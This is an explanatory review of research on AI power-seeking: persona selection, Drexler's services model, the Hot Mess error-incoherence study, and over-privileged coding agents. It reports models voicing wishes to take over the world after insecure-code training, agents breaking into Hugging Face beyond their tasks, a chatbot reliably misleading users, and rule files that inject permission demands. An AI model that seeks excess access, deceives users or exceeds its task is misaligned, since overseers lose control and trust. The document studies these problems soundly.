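Language models first learn to predict text, and much of that text is about people who want things. To continue a story in which a woman unknowingly asks a rival for a job reference, a language model needs some representation of what both characters want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that later training selects and refines one such character, the Assistant, which largely determines how the finished model behaves. The three work at Anthropic and credit the general idea to earlier writers.

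Whether a model seeks control then depends on the character its training and prompt evoke. A model playing a scrupulous employee would leave another team's budget alone, while the same model playing a scheming computer from a film might take it.

The best evidence comes from training with surprisingly broad effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly puts flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious person. Training on the same code does not have this effect when the user explicitly asks for insecure code, because following that request is not a sign of malice.

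Some statements that sound like evidence of a dangerous goal may come from fiction. When researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training rewarded this goal. The model probably picked it up from writing about AI takeovers, where it is a common example.

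It is unclear whether everything goal-directed about a model belongs to the character it plays, such as the Assistant. At one extreme, the network could be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own ends. At the other, it could be like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. A third possibility is that training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If developers reward long conversations, this mechanism might select whichever character keeps the user talking, even if no character has that aim.

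In one experiment, a user's message said that Claude Sonnet 4.5's task would be a dice calculation if a coin landed heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message ended before giving the result. Asked to continue the user's text, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many variants, the model before Assistant training usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the user's voice. This is evidence against a strict form of the operating-system view, though Marks and colleagues don't think it settles the matter.

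Evidence against the model would include an AI seeking control in ways that resembled no person or machine in its training text, or pursuing the same unusual goal while playing very different characters. Marks and colleagues accept that goal-directed behaviour can arise without characters, since programs have learned to play Go at a superhuman level with no human examples. Much more training by reward could have a similar effect on language models. The group had not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when such training expanded considerably.

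### Services that each do one job

Control can also build up in a system of programs when none of them seeks it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described advanced AI as a collection of services that perform bounded tasks, such as translation or design. Some of these services develop new ones. Drexler argued that a system made of rational agents need not maximise a utility function, and that such a collection is not equivalent to a single large agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that this description still fitted quite well, although language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated.

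Drexler accepts that such a system may still acquire resources. Someone may request this as a service, or it may happen as what he calls a tropism, the word for a plant's tendency to grow towards light. Suppose one program lists the permissions a software project might need, a second approves any list that resembles an earlier one, and a third copies the list to the next project. If each project adds two permissions and nobody removes any, the twentieth project has 40, though none of the three programs aims to accumulate permissions.

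Permissions pile up like this in ordinary computing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. In another analysis, 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub had more privileges than they needed. The excess lasts partly because the holders rarely use it. Finding that an AI system has far too many permissions therefore doesn't show that any part of the system sought them.

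An observer can test the services model by running each component alone. If one of them reaches beyond its task to gain control, the way the components are arranged does not fully explain the behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit the model badly because each had a bounded test to complete and many deliberately went beyond it. Drexler wrote that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in such systems needed further study.

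### Whether mistakes follow a pattern

If an AI system is pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend, its failures should tend to lead to the same kind of outcome. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent the failures of language models are by running the same tasks many times. They split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

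Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the results differ from each other. The team calls the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

For software repairs, the result is whether the model's code passes each of several tests. If it passes a test with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. These add up to $1-p$, so the variance share for that test is $p$. Over many tests, the variance share is roughly the chance that the model would pass a test it failed if it made a fresh attempt.

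The main experiments used Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included hard science questions, 5,700 general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and questions on topics such as self-preservation. On these tasks, models made more erratic errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This partly reflects difficulty, since models reason longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared attempts at the same question. They found more erratic errors in the longer half of attempts, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

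The results for capability were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

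Averaging several answers made errors less erratic, because variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging 32 answers should cut it to about 1/32. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo each action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail through something like industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* objects that their measure has little to do with incoherence in the usual sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one in a million would count as highly incoherent, yet could still be very good at getting what it pursues. The objection is right about the word, since a model that goes from never passing a hard test to passing it half the time becomes more "incoherent" by getting better. Members of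 Hägele's team agreed that the term had caused confusion and revised their blog post, but maintained that erratic errors would still be less dangerous because the bad behaviour would vary more between runs.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the result linking longer attempts to erratic errors. On many questions, a long argument can plausibly support more of the answers than a short one, so the pattern may come from the questions rather than the models. The comparison within each question doesn't rule this out. Hägele and colleagues have good evidence that long attempts and erratic errors go together, but not that longer reasoning causes the errors.

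A more important limit for the question of control, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that the study's tasks rewarded what the designers wanted. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. The chatbot trained on user ratings was rewarded for the wrong thing, and it learned to mislead users reliably.

### A coding agent that asks for too much

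Suppose a coding agent has ten bugs to fix in one repository. It needs access only to that repository, but asks for access to all of the company's code. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of similar behaviour. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30 per cent of the time.

An observer should first check whether someone else's instructions caused the request. Attackers can hide demands for permissions in the rule files that coding agents read. *Aletheia* (2026) presents a way to detect such demands by running the agent with all the requested permissions and then again with one removed. If the agent still completes the task, it didn't need that permission. The runs should be repeated because chance can make an unnecessary permission look necessary. If an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time with or without a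 permission, it will succeed with the permission and fail without it in 16 per cent of paired runs.

If the request does come from the agent, an expected utility model needs assumptions before it predicts anything. Suppose the agent values time saved on the repairs, waiting for approval takes ten minutes, and wider access saves two minutes per repair. Asking then saves a net ten minutes over ten repairs. The table compares this model with the others when the observer changes one thing at a time.

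| Model | Fifty repairs instead of ten | Wider access is useless | New instruction to use as little access as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Asks even if approval takes much longer | Stops once it knows | Stops if obeying is worth more to it than the time saved |
| Regulator triggered by errors | Asks more often if there are more errors | Keeps asking while errors continue | No change unless someone resets the trigger |
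| Learned rule | No change unless length affected what training rewarded | Keeps asking if the same cue is present | Changes if training covered similar instructions |
| Parts that can object | No change unless a part begins to object | Stops, because no part gains | Stops if a part now objects |
| Character | No change while the character stays the same | A careful engineer stops, a hoarder doesn't | Changes, probably along with other behaviour |
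| Services | Each new subtask may add requests | Keeps asking until someone edits the shared list | Changes only if it reaches the service that asks |

Some existing results bear on these predictions, though they concern agents choosing among tools they already had permission to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many agents switched to a more powerful tool after a weaker one failed for a temporary reason unrelated to privileges. A regulator would do this, and so would an agent following a learned rule such as "after an error, get more access". But a maximiser that didn't know the reason could also switch, taking the failure as a sign that the weaker tool wouldn't work. An observer could test for the difference by telling the agent that the network had briefly gone down. The maximiser should then try the weaker tool again, while the regulator would still ask for more access.

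*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling each tool with its privileges made agents less likely to use a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The labels had this effect on every model that did this at a measurable rate. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect, so the agents were responding to the content of the labels. This is evidence against explaining their behaviour by a regulator or a learned rule that takes no account of privilege. It doesn't distinguish a maximiser that gives some weight to caution from an agent playing the character of a careful engineer, because both would respond to the labels.

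Adding an instruction to use the least privilege made the labels more effective. Earlier work had found that such an instruction alone helped only a little after repeated failures. A maximiser might behave this way if failures made the powerful tool seem more valuable, and so might a system whose drive to finish gradually outweighs its drive to be careful. The character model can also explain it, since repeated failure may lead a language model to write like a frustrated person. Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its decisions seemed to get worse when it did.

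Changing two things at once would separate the models better. Suppose the maximiser treats breaking the instruction as equivalent to losing 30 minutes. With ten repairs, wider access saves only ten minutes, so the maximiser obeys. With fifty, wider access saves 90 minutes, so the maximiser asks for it anyway. A careful character should obey in both cases, as long as the longer task doesn't change the character. To check for such a change, the observer could give the agent all fifty repairs at the start and record whether it asks before doing any work. The maximiser would ask immediately, before any failures could have caused frustration.

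In the model with several parts, suppose that a part concerned with speed favours wider access and a part concerned with caution opposes it. The observer can give the agent wider access at the start of half the runs and let it change its access freely in every run. A maximiser with a clear preference would end up with the same access each time, whereas an agent whose parts can veto each other would keep whatever it started with.
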